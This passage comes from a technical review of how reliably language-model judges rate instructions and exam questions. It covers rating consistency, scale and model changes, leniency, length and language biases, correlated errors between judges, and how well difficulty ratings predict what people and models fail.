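If the same holds for instructions, defining Magpie's five difficulty labels should make the ratings more consistent across wordings, while adding more labels would probably make little difference. But the experiment covered only light edits. The researchers treat a rewritten or reordered rubric as a new rubric that needs its own test.

### Changing the scale

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had six judges score 5,497 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The items came from six benchmarks and included chatbot answers, summaries and pairs of sentences, but the judges did not rate instructions. They converted all scores to a range of 0 to 1 and calculated a form of intraclass correlation (ICC) that counts a constant shift in scores as disagreement.

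If the scale made no difference, the ICC would be close to 1. It averaged 0.96 for moral dilemmas and 0.95 for toxic language, but only 0.74 for the chatbot answers in MT-Bench. On MT-Bench, it was 0.87 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.48 for the much smaller Mistral 7B.

The change of scale may not explain all of this disagreement. The judges ran at temperature 1, so their scores would have varied even on a single scale, and Haldar and Hockenmaier found a lot of such variation on MT-Bench. Repeating the ratings on the same scale would show how much disagreement the change of scale adds. Until someone does that for a given judge, it's unsafe to treat a 7 out of 10 from one run as equivalent to a 3.5 out of 5 from another.

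### Changing the model

A provider can update a model without changing its name. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) lists these updates among the reasons to repeat a measurement, even at temperature 0.

A new model version can change how well ratings track difficulty. In Xiong and colleagues' study, Gemma 3 27B and its successor, Gemma 4 31B, each rated the difficulty of the exam questions from 0 to 100. The Spearman correlation between the ratings and how hard test-takers found the questions rose with the newer version from 0.08 to 0.35 on the USMLE and from 0.15 to 0.41 on the PANCE. These figures don't show how often the two versions agreed. But if a builder rated half a log with each, Gemma 3's ratings would be a much weaker guide to difficulty than Gemma 4's.

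Agreement between judges from different companies varies widely across studies. In *Automated Generation of Complexity-Validated Decision Scenarios Using Large Language Models* (2026), five judges from five companies rated the complexity of descriptions of decisions, which are more like instructions than responses. They agreed almost perfectly, with an ICC of 0.997 and a Fleiss' kappa of 0.971. The six judges in the study by Li, Zhao and colleagues had an ICC of only 0.63 on MT-Bench's chatbot answers, compared with 0.90 for twelve people.

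The choice of items may explain much of this difference. An ICC rises when the items vary widely, so a mixture of very simple and very complex scenarios would produce a high figure even if the judges disagreed about those in the middle. Judges would probably agree less on a log in which most requests are "medium". The near-perfect figures also cover only the 44 scenarios for which all five judges gave usable ratings.

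### What averaging can remove

Suppose a judge's repeated ratings of an instruction have a standard deviation of 0.8 points. If the errors are independent, the mean of n ratings has a standard deviation of 0.8/√n, or 0.4 points for four ratings and 0.2 for sixteen.

Now suppose that the judge always assumes the slow database needs only an index, when it really needs a redesign, and that this makes every difficulty rating 1.5 points too low on average. The mean of four ratings is also 1.5 points too low on average. The typical total error barely falls:

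One rating: √(0.8² + 1.5²) = 1.70

Mean of four: √(0.4² + 1.5²) ≈ 1.55

A builder who looks only at the spread of the four ratings would therefore be too confident in the result.

Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, measured how much error repeated ratings share. Seven models judged whether responses to reasoning questions matched a reference answer, ten times each at temperature 0.7. On a set with equal numbers of correct and incorrect responses, the correlation r between repeated ratings of the same response was between 0.50 and 0.93, even after separating correct responses from incorrect ones. The number of independent ratings that N repeats are worth is

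N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

Ten ratings from the least correlated judge were worth 1.81 independent ratings, and ten from the most correlated judge were worth 1.07. As N grows, N_eff approaches 1/r, so with r = 0.5 even a thousand ratings are worth less than two independent ones.

Suppose the 0.8 in the earlier example is the standard deviation of the judge's total error across many instructions, and r is 0.7. By the same formula, the error in the mean of four ratings then has a standard deviation of 0.8 × √((1 + 3 × 0.7)/4) ≈ 0.70, not 0.4.

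Repetition can still help when a judge's ratings often change between runs. Haldar and Hockenmaier found that a majority vote over three runs improved accuracy on the summaries by 2.3 percentage points for Llama, 2.5 for DeepSeek and 1.2 for Qwen3. But using a better judge usually helps more. Xiong and colleagues found that increasing the number of comparisons per PANCE question from 5 to 40 raised Gemma 3's correlation with real difficulty only from 0.056 to 0.062, while Gemma 4 reached 0.402 with 5 comparisons.

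### Why agreement doesn't show that judges are right

Using several models instead of one should help less if they make the same mistakes, and they often do. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine judges on recognising relationships such as contradiction in 1,000 items. All nine were right on 290 items and wrong on 51. If their errors were independent, all nine would be expected to be wrong on fewer than one. If the nine gave the same wrong label on those 51 items, about 15% of their unanimous verdicts (51 out of 341) were wrong. The average correlation between judges' errors was 0.391, which gives 2.18 independent votes under the same formula for N_eff.

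Models from different companies can still make the same errors. *Automated Generation of Complexity-Validated Decision Scenarios* argues that agreement among its five judges reflects more than a bias shared within one model family, but acknowledges that this shows consistency rather than correctness. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges comparing responses were equivalent to only 3.51 independent ones, and that differences in model family, prompt style or training seed didn't eliminate the shared errors. Judges of instructions could share errors too. For example, they might all rate a simple request as hard because it's full of technical terms.

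A single judge can also give consistent answers that are wrong. Gemma 3 gave the same answer in both orders for 82% of the PANCE pairs, the second-highest rate among the six judges. But on those pairs, it picked the question test-takers found harder only 54% of the time, barely better than guessing. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) therefore reports how often a judge repeats its score separately from how well it agrees with people.

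Disagreement between judges is more informative than agreement, because if two judges use the same definition and scale but rate the same instruction 3 and 5, at least one of them is wrong.

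## Systematic bias in ratings of instructions

A judge can give consistent ratings and agree with other judges, yet always err in the same direction. It might rate most requests too highly, or rate every long request as hard. Such errors are most harmful when they depend on a feature of the request, such as its length, subject or language, because anyone who selects requests by rating then also selects for that feature. Researchers have measured most of these biases on chatbot responses or student essays, and only a few on questions or users' requests.

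### Good requests or a generous judge

The quality labels that Djuhera and colleagues collected for Tulu and SmolTalk sit mostly at the top of the scale:

| Label | Tulu | SmolTalk |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 62.8% | 61.2% |
| Good | 20.3% | 23.8% |
| Average | 5.8% | 6.4% |
| Poor | 6.0% | 3.9% |
| Very poor | 5.0% | 4.6% |

The SmolTalk counts add up to about 307,000 examples, but the labelled dataset has over a million. The judge labelled about half of Tulu "hard", 21% "easy", 18% "medium" and 8% "very hard".

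The high quality ratings may be deserved. The makers of both datasets filtered their data, and language models wrote many of the requests. But a lenient judge could produce the same figures. Suppose the judge gives "good" or "excellent" to 95% of the requests that deserve it. Two very different situations then lead to the same total of 83%:

- If 85% of requests deserve it, and the judge also passes 15% of the rest: 0.85 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.83
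- If 60% of requests deserve it, and the judge also passes 65% of the rest: 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.65 = 0.83

There is some evidence for both explanations. The judge, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, does use the low labels, and rated about 101,000 Tulu requests "poor" or "very poor". In their later study of preference data, Djuhera and colleagues found that Llama rated 35% of the requests in one dataset, HelpSteer, "average" or worse, compared with less than 25% in the other four. But when they gave 30,000 examples from each of Tulu and SmolTalk to a second judge, Qwen2-72B-Instruct, it chose "excellent" far more often than Llama had for the same requests, so the difference came from the judges. Human labels for a few hundred requests would show whether Llama is too generous as well.

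The share of "hard" requests is just as ambiguous, because judges can overrate or underrate difficulty. In *What Makes Medical Examination Items Difficult?*, Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026) had twelve models rate the difficulty of questions from the USMLE and PANCE medical exams as percentiles. The questions' real percentiles averaged about 50. GPT-5.6 Sol's ratings averaged 19 on the USMLE and 12 on the PANCE, while Gemma 3 27B's averaged 53 and 47. A strong model may underrate difficulty because facts that students find hard are easy for it.

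*QuantumBench* (2025), a set of 769 physics questions, shows the opposite error. Human experts placed most of the questions at level 2 or 3 out of 5. GPT-5-chat, given the same criteria, spread them about evenly over levels 2 to 4.

Language models that judge essays also differ in severity. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) found that the average scores of twelve judges spanned 219 points on a 1,000-point scale. Yet all twelve had correlations with human scores between 0.47 and 0.56, so comparing them by correlation alone would miss the difference in severity. Moving to a newer version of the same model shifted scores by up to 133 points.

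The prompt also affects leniency. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), the leniency rate of judges classifying responses fell from 81.3% with a basic prompt to 52.4% with a long, detailed one, although their accuracy was similar with both.

### Favourite scores

A language model rating on a 100-point scale may use only a few of the available scores. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that every judge it tested on responses tended to give certain scores, which varied by judge. The same happens with exam questions. Xiong and colleagues found that Gemma 4 31B used only 8 different scores on 158 PANCE questions, all between 10 and 65. GPT-5.6 Sol never went above 68 on the USMLE or 58 on the PANCE. Selecting questions that GPT-5.6 Sol rated above 70 would therefore yield none from either exam, although about 30% should be rated that high.

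A rubric can spread out the scores. Xiong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 5 several hundred other exam questions with their real difficulty and had it write a rubric. With the rubric, Gemma 4 used 35 different scores on the PANCE questions instead of 8. But the rubric lowered the rank correlation between scores and real difficulty on both exams for all five commercial models.

The rubric can still help a builder who needs broad difficulty levels. On the USMLE, it moved Claude Opus 5's scores closer to the right part of the scale, raising agreement with five real difficulty bands from a weighted kappa of 0.20 to 0.33. It did not improve the order of the questions, and the rank correlation stayed at 0.44.

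### Technical subjects

Some biases come from the rubric, so a better judge wouldn't remove them. Li and colleagues acknowledge that BenchBuilder's seven criteria may favour technical requests. The average topic scores are consistent with this, with game development and mathematical proofs scoring high and "Flirty Texting Strategies" scoring low. A request for help ending a long friendship kindly may be very hard to answer well, but it would meet few of the criteria.

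Magpie's quality prompt doesn't include technical accuracy as a criterion, yet its labels vary greatly by subject. The table gives the share of requests that Djuhera and colleagues' judge labelled "excellent".

| Task | Tulu | SmolTalk |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | 96.0% | 88.2% |
| Coding and debugging | 71.2% | 81.7% |
| Creative writing | 46.1% | 44.7% |
| Information seeking | 33.9% | 43.4% |
| Advice seeking | 26.1% | 48.3% |

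Keeping only the "excellent" requests would raise the share of maths in Tulu from 36% to 55% and cut the share of advice seeking from 3.2% to 1.3%.

This gap may reflect how complete the instructions are rather than a bias. Models wrote much of Tulu's maths, and a textbook-style problem usually contains everything needed to solve it, while requests for advice often leave out the user's circumstances. To separate the two explanations, a builder could delete one necessary fact from each of 100 maths problems and 100 requests for advice. If the judge lowers its ratings for the advice requests but still rates the maths problems "excellent", it is biased towards maths.

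The difficulty labels are less skewed towards maths. In Tulu, maths makes up 36% of the data and 37% of the requests labelled "hard". In SmolTalk, it makes up 23% of the data but 47% of the requests labelled "very hard", which could reflect either harder problems or bias in the labels.

### Length and detail

Long requests often ask for more, so a model judging difficulty may use length as a proxy. The proxy is unreliable when the extra words add no work.

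The closest evidence comes from *Student Use of LLMs and the Limits of AI-Generated Question Difficulty* (An and Wang, 2026). Two models wrote 378 multiple-choice questions for data science courses and labelled each one easy, medium or hard. Questions with harder labels were longer, had longer answer options and more often contained numbers. But across the 311 questions used in class, the labels had a correlation of only 0.06 with how often students answered wrongly. Questions with longer options were slightly easier, with a correlation of −0.18.

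About 70% of the questions were so easy that every student got them right, which limits the correlation. By a rough calculation, perfect labels could still have reached a correlation of about 0.8. The larger problem is that the models wrote the questions to fit the labels. The study therefore shows how models write a "hard" question, which may differ from how they rate one written by a user.

Other evidence is indirect. *QuantumBench* suggests that long descriptions and many equations made GPT-5-chat overrate difficulty, but doesn't test this. Claude Opus 5 didn't treat question length as a major source of difficulty when it wrote its rubrics from real exam results, so a judge that relied on length would do badly on those exams.

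Studies of responses have tested length more directly. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites findings that judges favour longer answers more than people do. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) padded computer programs with functions that did nothing. One function had no consistent effect on judges' scores, but adding more raised the scores. A test with a single sentence of padding could likewise miss a bias that several paragraphs would reveal. No published study seems to have padded users' requests and measured the change in their ratings.

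### Unpolished, non-English and model-written requests

Djuhera and colleagues describe a conversation in which a model is supposed to imitate the cartoon character Johnny Bravo. The judge rated the request "poor", partly because the name was misspelled as "Jhonny" and partly because the conversation began with the assistant. Neither flaw would stop a reader from understanding the request. This is one example, and because the rating had two causes, we can't tell how much the typo mattered.

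Larger studies have used other kinds of text. In *Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese* (2026), six models rated writing by non-native speakers lower, especially for fluency, even without being told who had written it. In *What Makes a Good Response?* (2026), a model and human raters scored interview answers. Of the 40 largest disagreements, 19 involved unexplained jargon and ten involved brief replies such as "mm-hmm", which the model rated lower than people did on most measures. Models and human raters might also disagree about an expert's terse request full of abbreviations.

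Whether a rating should take polish into account depends on what the rating is for. *Lost in Translation* (2026) found that less fluent prompts had little effect on grammar errors in models' answers, but that poorly organised prompts tended to get poorly organised answers. If the rating is meant to predict the quality of the answer, it might therefore help to mark down jumbled requests, but probably not typos.

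Judges may also rate the same content differently in different languages, since they were trained on far less text in some languages than in others. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found inconsistent judgments of matching responses across languages, with the worst performance in languages that have little training data. Mehrabi and colleagues' multilingual study also rated responses. The labels for Tulu and SmolTalk are of little use for studying this bias, because 95% of Tulu and 99% of SmolTalk is in English. No published study appears to compare clarity or difficulty ratings for the same user requests in several languages.

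A judge could also make the opposite error and favour requests that sound like its own writing. A model assigns high probability to text worded as it would word it, and may rate such text as clearer. Judges do favour their own responses, but nobody seems to have tested directly whether this bias extends to instructions.

The labels from Djuhera and colleagues are only weak evidence that a model favors data from a related model. Qwen2-72B-Instruct largely avoided the lower quality labels, particularly on SmolTalk, and the related Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct generated about 18% of that dataset. But Qwen2-72B-Instruct also gave higher ratings than the other judge on Tulu, so general leniency could explain the pattern.

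A fair test has two models reword the same requests and then rate both versions. Suppose the average clarity ratings are:

| | Model A's wording | Model B's wording |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| Judge B | 4.1 | 4.2 |

Judge A rates its own wording 0.3 points higher than B's, and judge B rates its own 0.1 points higher than A's, so on average they prefer their own wording by 0.2 points. Because both judges rate both sets, a generous judge or a model that writes more clearly would not produce this result on its own.

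### Ratings that influence each other

When a judge sees several instructions together, their order can affect the result. Xiong and colleagues also showed judges each pair of exam questions in both orders, with and without a rubric. The rubric made the judges less consistent in 11 of the 14 combinations of judge and exam. One possible reason is that different criteria favour different questions, and the order affects which criterion stands out.

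If a judge changes its answer when the order of two instructions is reversed, it has picked the same position twice, which can happen through chance or bias. If 90 out of 100 such changes favour the first position, the judge has a strong position bias. If the changes split about evenly between the two positions, the cause is mostly noise.

In a longer batch, the judge sees its earlier ratings when it writes each new one. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) concludes that showing a judge prior scores makes its new scores less independent. The paper studied generated content, and no published test seems to cover batches of more than two instructions. A builder can check for this effect by rating the same batch in several random orders and comparing each instruction's average rating when it appears near the start with its average when it appears near the end.

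A judge's ratings of a single instruction can also be distorted by the halo effect, in which an overall impression influences the score on every criterion. For example, a judge might rate a neatly written request as complete even though it lacks a crucial number. Sunkavalli measured halo in essay scores by checking whether a judge's scores on different criteria were still correlated after accounting for the quality of the essay and the severity of the judge. Rating each criterion in a separate call halved the effect. It is unclear whether models show more halo than trained people, because two methods of comparison gave different results. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also has its judges rate one criterion at a time by default, to avoid halo.

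Ratings of questions and instructions may also show a halo effect, where one label influences another. In An and Wang's study, the models wrote each difficulty label together with a level on Bloom's taxonomy, which ranks mental tasks from recalling facts to creating something new. The two labels had a correlation of 0.90, but neither tracked how well students did. Djuhera and colleagues report minimal correlation between Magpie's difficulty and quality labels, which is evidence against a strong halo effect between them. However, Magpie collects these labels with separate prompts, so the result doesn't show that asking for both at once would be safe. A weak halo effect could also go unnoticed if hard requests tend to be less clear, because the lower clarity would partly cancel it out.

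### How judges weigh the criteria

A judge asked for a single "quality" rating must decide how much each criterion counts. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied these weights using 50,013 pairs of responses. For each pair, 21 judges chose the better response and, separately, the response that had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, correctness and detail.

Judges often saw the same differences but valued them differently. After leaving out two judges with severe position bias, Cao and colleagues found that pairs of judges who chose different winners still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. They then estimated each judge's weights with a logistic model:

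P(prefers A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + Σ w_k × d_k)))

Here d_k indicates which response has more of attribute k, w_k is the weight the judge gives that attribute, and b is a constant. Suppose A is clearer (d = 1), B is more detailed (d = −1), and b is 0. A judge that gives clarity a weight of 1.0 and detail a weight of 0.4 has a 65% probability of preferring A. A second judge with the weights reversed has a 35% probability of preferring A, although both judges agree about the clarity and detail of each response.

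The estimated weights were stable within each judge but differed between judges. Gemma 4 31B gave more weight to following instructions than to correctness, while Gemma 3 27B gave more weight to empathy than to correctness. The datasets used as standards for comparison also differed. Longer responses tended to be preferred in Nectar but not in PPE Best-of-K, so a judge's preference for length counts as correct when compared with Nectar and as an error when compared with PPE Best-of-K.

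When Cao and colleagues learned new weights from each dataset's labels, the judges' average agreement with those labels rose from 66.5% to 72.0%. The study covers only responses, but the same approach could work for instructions, with weights learned for separate ratings such as clarity and completeness. New weights won't fix errors in the separate ratings. When judges preferred different responses, they agreed on factual accuracy only 64.2% of the time.

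### Changing one feature at a time

Comparing the average ratings of long and short requests can't show a length bias, because long requests may really be harder. A better test changes one feature of a request and keeps everything else the same:

1. Take about 200 requests from the log, including some with middling ratings, which have room to move in either direction.
2. Make a copy of each with only one feature changed, such as its length, spelling or language. Have a person check that the task is still the same.
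3. Make another copy with a few harmless changes of wording, to measure how much ratings shift after any edit.
4. Rate every version in a separate call, several times each, and average the differences from the original.

Suppose padding raises rated difficulty by 0.30 points on average, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.9. The standard error is 0.9/√200 ≈ 0.06, so the 95% confidence interval is about 0.18 to 0.42. If the harmless rewording raises ratings by 0.05, about 0.25 points of the increase come from the padding. The builder should also count how many requests cross the cut-off for selection, since a small average increase can move many requests from just below it to above it.

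An example request is "How many 40-litre bags of compost do I need to fill a raised bed 2 m long, 1 m wide and 30 cm deep?" The bed holds 600 litres, so the answer is 15 bags. The padded version adds that the bed is blue, that a neighbour recommended the shop and that the delivery comes on Thursday. A third version is a faithful translation into Swahili.

| Rating | Change after padding | Change after translation |
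|---|---|---|
| Clarity | A rise means the judge mistakes detail for clarity. A small fall may be fair, because the question is harder to find. | A fall suggests a language bias if a fluent speaker finds the translation equally clear. |
| Completeness | Any consistent change is an error, because the padding contains nothing needed for the answer. | Any consistent change is an error, because the facts are the same. |
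| Difficulty | A rise suggests a length bias, unless the padding really causes more failures. | A rise is wrong if the rating is for fluent Swahili speakers, but may be right for models that are weak in Swahili. |

If the difficulty rating is meant to predict failures by particular models, the builder can check whether a change in the rating is a bias by having those models attempt all three versions of the instruction. Suppose the judge raises its difficulty rating from 2 to 3 for both the padded and the Swahili versions. If the models fail 4% of the time on the plain and padded versions but 20% of the time on the Swahili version, the higher rating is justified for Swahili but is a bias for padding.

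The plain compost request would probably get top marks for completeness, so it can't show whether padding inflates that rating. Omitting the depth of the bed solves this, because nobody can work out the number of bags without it. If adding the blue paint, the neighbour and the Thursday delivery raises this version's completeness rating, the judge is rewarding the amount of detail rather than the information the task needs.

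## Whether difficulty ratings match what people and models find hard

A judge's difficulty ratings can be repeatable and unaffected by length but still be poor predictors of which instructions people or models fail. Exam questions can be used to check this, because many people have answered them and the exam boards know how many got each one right. The judges in the exam studies below rated questions rather than responses, but none rated ordinary users' requests.

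### Twenty-one models on four exams

In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) had 21 models estimate how hard students would find 667 questions from the USMLE medical exam, 793 from Cambridge English reading tests, and 2,723 from the SAT, a US college admission test. The models saw each question with its answer options and correct answer. The table gives the Spearman correlation between the models' estimates and the real difficulty.

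| Judge | Average | USMLE | Cambridge reading | SAT reading and writing | SAT maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| Llama2-7B | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Mean of all 21 | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.41 |

If ratings and real difficulty both follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.28 means the judge picks the harder of two random questions about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4.1's average of 0.44 corresponds to about 65%, and the mean of 0.13 on the medical exam corresponds to about 54%.

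The weakest models did worst, but among the stronger models, greater capability did not reliably lead to better results. GPT-5 did better than GPT-4.1 on the medical exam but much worse on SAT maths.

The stronger judges also underestimated difficulty, rating most questions within a narrow band near the easy end even though real difficulty varied widely. Their ratings agreed more with each other than with the students' results.

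Combining judges helped only where several were already good. On SAT maths, averaging the ratings of the best 14 judges raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.66, and adding more lowered it. On the medical exam, adding even the first few judges made the result worse. Li, Chen and colleagues added the judges in order of their performance, which someone building a rating system can't do without knowing the real difficulties.

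Li, Chen and colleagues also had each model rate the questions from the viewpoint of a weak, an average and a strong student. No single viewpoint helped reliably, but averaging the ratings from all the prompts raised the mean correlation from 0.28 to 0.35, and GPT-5's from 0.34 to 0.47. The researchers attribute this to noise cancelling out rather than to successful role-play. Some of the gain may also come from breaking ties, because an average of several ratings has more possible values than one rating.

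Finally, they tested whether the ratings predicted the judges' own errors. For each judge, they calculated the chance that a question it answered wrongly had a higher difficulty rating than one it answered correctly. The average was 0.56, close to the 0.50 expected from guessing, and GPT-5 did best with 0.67. The judges were estimating difficulty for students and had been given the correct answer, so this doesn't quite test self-knowledge. Still, a builder can't use ratings made for students to predict which questions the judge itself will fail.

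### Why difficulty depends on who is answering

The Rasch model, the simplest form of item response theory, gives each test-taker an ability θ and each question a difficulty β. The chance of a correct answer depends only on the difference between them:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − β)))

A test-taker with ability 1 has a probability of 1 / (1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.73 of answering a question of difficulty 0 correctly. For a test-taker with ability 4, the probability is 1 / (1 + e⁻⁴) ≈ 0.98.

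| | Ability 1 | Ability 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty 0 | 73% | 98% |
| Difficulty 2 | 27% | 88% |

The second question is hard for the first test-taker, who usually fails it, and fairly easy for the other.

Results from strong test-takers also reveal little about which easy questions are harder. If 21 test-takers with ability 4 attempt two questions, we expect about 0.4 failures on one of difficulty 0 and about 0.14 on one of difficulty −1. Most of the time nobody fails either, and then the results don't show which question is harder.

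Li, Chen and colleagues ran into this problem when they fitted the Rasch model to the 21 models' own answers. On about three quarters of the medical questions, at least 90% of the models answered correctly. The same was true of 70% of the third that people found hardest. The resulting difficulties correlated with human difficulty at only 0.13 on the medical exam and 0.39 on SAT maths. These correlations are about the same as the average judge's, at 0.13 and 0.41. The paper describes them as worse than the models' ratings, but this is true only of the best judges' ratings.

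The Rasch model also assumes that questions have the same order of difficulty for everyone. A more able group fails less often but finds the same questions hardest. That assumption may not hold between people and language models. In *RIDE*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) fitted the Rasch model to 35 language models' answers to 2,000 advanced maths questions, and state that the result measures difficulty for models rather than for people. They then trained a model to rewrite contest questions so that other models would fail them more often.

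Some of the rewrites changed only the wording or the numbers, or added irrelevant information. Models still went from right to wrong on these far more often than from wrong to right. Li, Xu and colleagues assume that people would find these rewrites no harder, but they didn't test this. Irrelevant information probably slows people down too. If the assumption holds at least for the changes in wording, a judge that rates only the underlying maths will miss part of what makes a question hard for a model.

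There is evidence that people and models can find the same questions hard. *Easy2Hard-Bench* (2024) is a collection of questions with standardised difficulty labels. According to *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025), the labels come from people's results for maths contests, programming contests and chess puzzles, and from models' results for school maths, science and common-sense questions. When people ranked questions from the model-labelled group for *Easy2Hard-Bench*, the majority's order matched the models' results well. But the rankings were based on people's opinions of difficulty, which can differ from failure rates.

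### Newer judges call hard questions easy

Low ratings are common well beyond those four exams. In *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs*, Brant, Kühn and Pang (2026) had ten models rate 1,031 questions from ENEM, Brazil's national high school exam, on a scale from 1 to 10. With each model's best prompt, the correlation with real difficulty ranged from 0.10 for a small Llama model to 0.37 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These correlations slightly overstate the models' accuracy, because the team picked the best of up to eight prompts after seeing the results. But the models saw English translations and written descriptions of the exam's figures, which may have made their ratings less accurate.

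Every model underestimated the questions' difficulty, most by about one point and OpenAI's o3 by about three. The exact gap depends on how Brant and colleagues converted the official difficulties to a ten-point scale. They found that adding a constant to the ratings corrected much of the error, but this can't fix mistakes in how a model ranks the questions.

They also compared the judges with a rule that gives every question the average difficulty. The rule had a typical error (root mean square) of 1.19 points, lower than any judge's, but it is useless for choosing questions because it rates them all the same. The small Llama model had the lowest error of the judges, 1.40 points, but also the lowest correlation of all ten. Its ratings stayed close to the middle of the scale, which kept its errors small but made it rank the questions poorly.

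Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, had several GPT models label 217 questions from a college admission test as easy, medium or hard, instead of rating them on a numerical scale. GPT-4.1 at temperature 0 labelled 62% of the questions correctly. GPT-5 labelled 39% correctly, and labelled none of the 65 hard questions as hard. GPT-5.4 labelled 37% correctly, and labelled three of the hard questions as hard. The study shares several researchers, and probably many questions, with the one on the four exams, so the two aren't independent.

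These scores greatly understate how well the newer models spot hard questions. The published percentages are detailed enough to recover the counts, and the table shows the effect of lowering the newer models' cut-off by one label.

| Judge | Labels kept | Questions kept | Actually hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Hard | 35 | 28 |
| GPT-5 | Medium or hard | 36 | 28 |
| GPT-5.4 | Medium or hard | 37 | 28 |

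Each of the three judges finds 28 of the 65 hard questions, and between 76% and 80% of the questions it selects are hard, compared with 30% of the whole set. The newer models' "medium" label works about as well as GPT-4.1's "hard", so a builder who switches judges but still keeps only questions labelled "hard" would get none from GPT-5 and five from GPT-5.4. Each judge misses more than half of the hard questions, and moving the cut-off doesn't fix this.

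More reasoning made GPT-5's labels worse. Its weighted kappa, which penalises an error of two levels more than an error of one, fell from 0.41 with minimal reasoning to 0.20 with the default amount. In a larger test of 1,338 questions, asking GPT-5 to respond as a weak student raised kappa from 0.14 to 0.43. The same change made GPT-4.1 much better at identifying hard questions but worse at identifying easy ones, as we would expect if taking a weak student's viewpoint mainly makes the model rate questions as harder.

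In-context examples helped GPT-5 slightly but lowered GPT-4.1's kappa from 0.58 to 0.51 with three examples and to 0.47 with nine. ConvBERT, a much smaller model that Wang and colleagues had trained on about a thousand questions of known difficulty, had the highest kappa, 0.63. Its lead over GPT-4.1 is small for a test of 217 questions, but it is far cheaper to run.

Tabib and Deedar (2025) found an even larger shift in *Toward Trustworthy Difficulty Assessments*, where they had GPT-4o label 1,825 programming problems from the practice site LeetCode. Of the 385 that LeetCode calls hard, GPT-4o labelled 321 easy, 43 medium and 21 hard. But they had removed or paraphrased the problems' numerical limits, which can determine how hard a problem is. For example, a program that compares every pair in a list is easy to write and works for a hundred items, but for ten million it would need some 50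 trillion comparisons, so the programmer has to find a cleverer method.

A conventional statistical model labelled the problems with 86% accuracy, compared with 38% for GPT-4o. The statistical model was given the numerical limits and the share of users' submissions that succeeded, which is almost a direct measure of difficulty. The gap therefore reflects the value of that information more than any weakness of language models.

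### Simulating a classroom

Instead of rating a question, a model can answer it many times while playing different students. Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Take Out Your Calculators*, tested this on 631 multiple-choice maths questions from a US national assessment of pupils in grades 4, 8 and 12. The method has four steps:

1. Describe four levels of skill, using the assessment's own definitions.
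2. Have the model answer each question as 300 pupils: 75 at the lowest level, 105 at the next, 75 at the third and 45 at the top.
3. Mark each answer right or wrong against the answer key.
4. Use the share of correct answers as the prediction, or fit a Rasch model to estimate each question's difficulty.

When the same models predicted pupils' success rates directly, without simulating a classroom, the correlations with the real rates were between −0.14 and 0.14. GPT-4o did no better, at 0.01 to 0.15. For selected models, simulated classrooms gave correlations from about 0.4 to 0.78. Averaging three Gemma models gave 0.75, 0.76 and 0.82 for the three grades. At 0.82, the method would pick the harder of two random questions about 81% of the time, under the same bell-curve assumption as before.

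The three Gemma models were chosen because they did well on these questions, so their combined result is probably too high. Averaging all ten models avoided that problem and still gave 0.72 to 0.74.

Acquaye and colleagues suggest that models that are weaker at maths simulate pupils better, because a model that always answers correctly is poor at producing believable mistakes. Gemma 2 9B answered 72% of the questions correctly and had correlations of 0.61 to 0.74, while Qwen2.5 32B answered 93% correctly and had correlations of 0.51 to 0.62. But Llama 3 8B answered 81% correctly and had lower correlations than both, at 0.42 to 0.44, so a model's family seems to matter at least as much as its skill at maths.

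Li, Chen and colleagues had found that role-play barely affects models' accuracy. Telling a model to act as a weak student typically changed its accuracy by less than one percentage point. Their prompts said little about what a weak student can do, and many of their models were strong. The simulated classrooms used fuller descriptions and included weaker models, which may explain why they worked. A builder can easily check whether a simulation has failed by seeing if its "weak" and "strong" pupils score equally well.

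The method takes much more computation than rating, since a class of 300 answering 631 questions produces 189,300 answers. For Gemma 2 9B, a class of 50 was nearly as good, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.67. Giving the 50 pupils varied first names raised the correlations to between 0.66 and 0.74, but the researchers couldn't establish why.

Simulated pupils often failed the questions that real pupils found hard, but made different mistakes. Their most common wrong answer matched that of real pupils only 31% to 47% of the time, compared with 20% to 25% for guessing. The method also needs an answer key, so it is hard to apply to requests such as "Write a cover letter for this job".

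GPT-4o's direct ratings had a correlation of 0.55 with real difficulty on SAT maths, but at most 0.15 on the national assessment, another maths test for US school pupils. The two studies used different prompts and recorded real difficulty differently, but the gap is large enough that a builder can't assume a judge's result on one set of questions will hold for another.

### Comparing questions in pairs

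Another proposal is to ask a judge which of two questions is harder. *Question Difficulty Ranking for Multiple-Choice Reading Comprehension* (2024) describes a simple version, in which the judge compares each question with several others chosen at random, and a question's score is the number of times the judge picks it as harder. The judge no longer has to decide what a rating of 7 means, so a tendency to rate everything low doesn't affect the scores.

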